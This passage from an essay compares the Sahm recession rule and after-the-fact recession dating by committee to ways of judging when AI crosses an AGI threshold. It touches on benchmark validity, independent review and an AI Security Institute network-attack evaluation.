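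The rule had worked because a rise in unemployment of that size usually meant the same thing, until the labour market changed. A benchmark score can also change its meaning when a developer adopts a new harness or trains a model on tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

Sahm proposed the rule as a trigger for automatic payments to households. If Congress had adopted it, the government would have sent out money in 2024 even though there was no recession. That would have been expensive, but people may accept an occasional false alarm if the alternative is waiting a year for help.

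Both methods could work for AI. A fast rule could trigger temporary safeguards, and a committee could later weigh benchmarks, controlled trials and the work AI was actually doing to decide whether it had crossed the threshold. Like the economists, the committee could date a crossing to well before its announcement, so it could eventually judge Brockman's suggestion about Astra. Its members would need to be independent of the AI companies, since a verdict on AGI could affect far more money than the date of a past recession.

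Sahm could check her recession rule against several past recessions, but an AGI rule can't be checked this way because there are no past arrivals of AGI. Researchers can do this only for narrower thresholds that some models have already crossed. For example, they could look for the earlier test result that best predicted which models would finish the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, and then see whether it also predicts success on the next, harder simulation.
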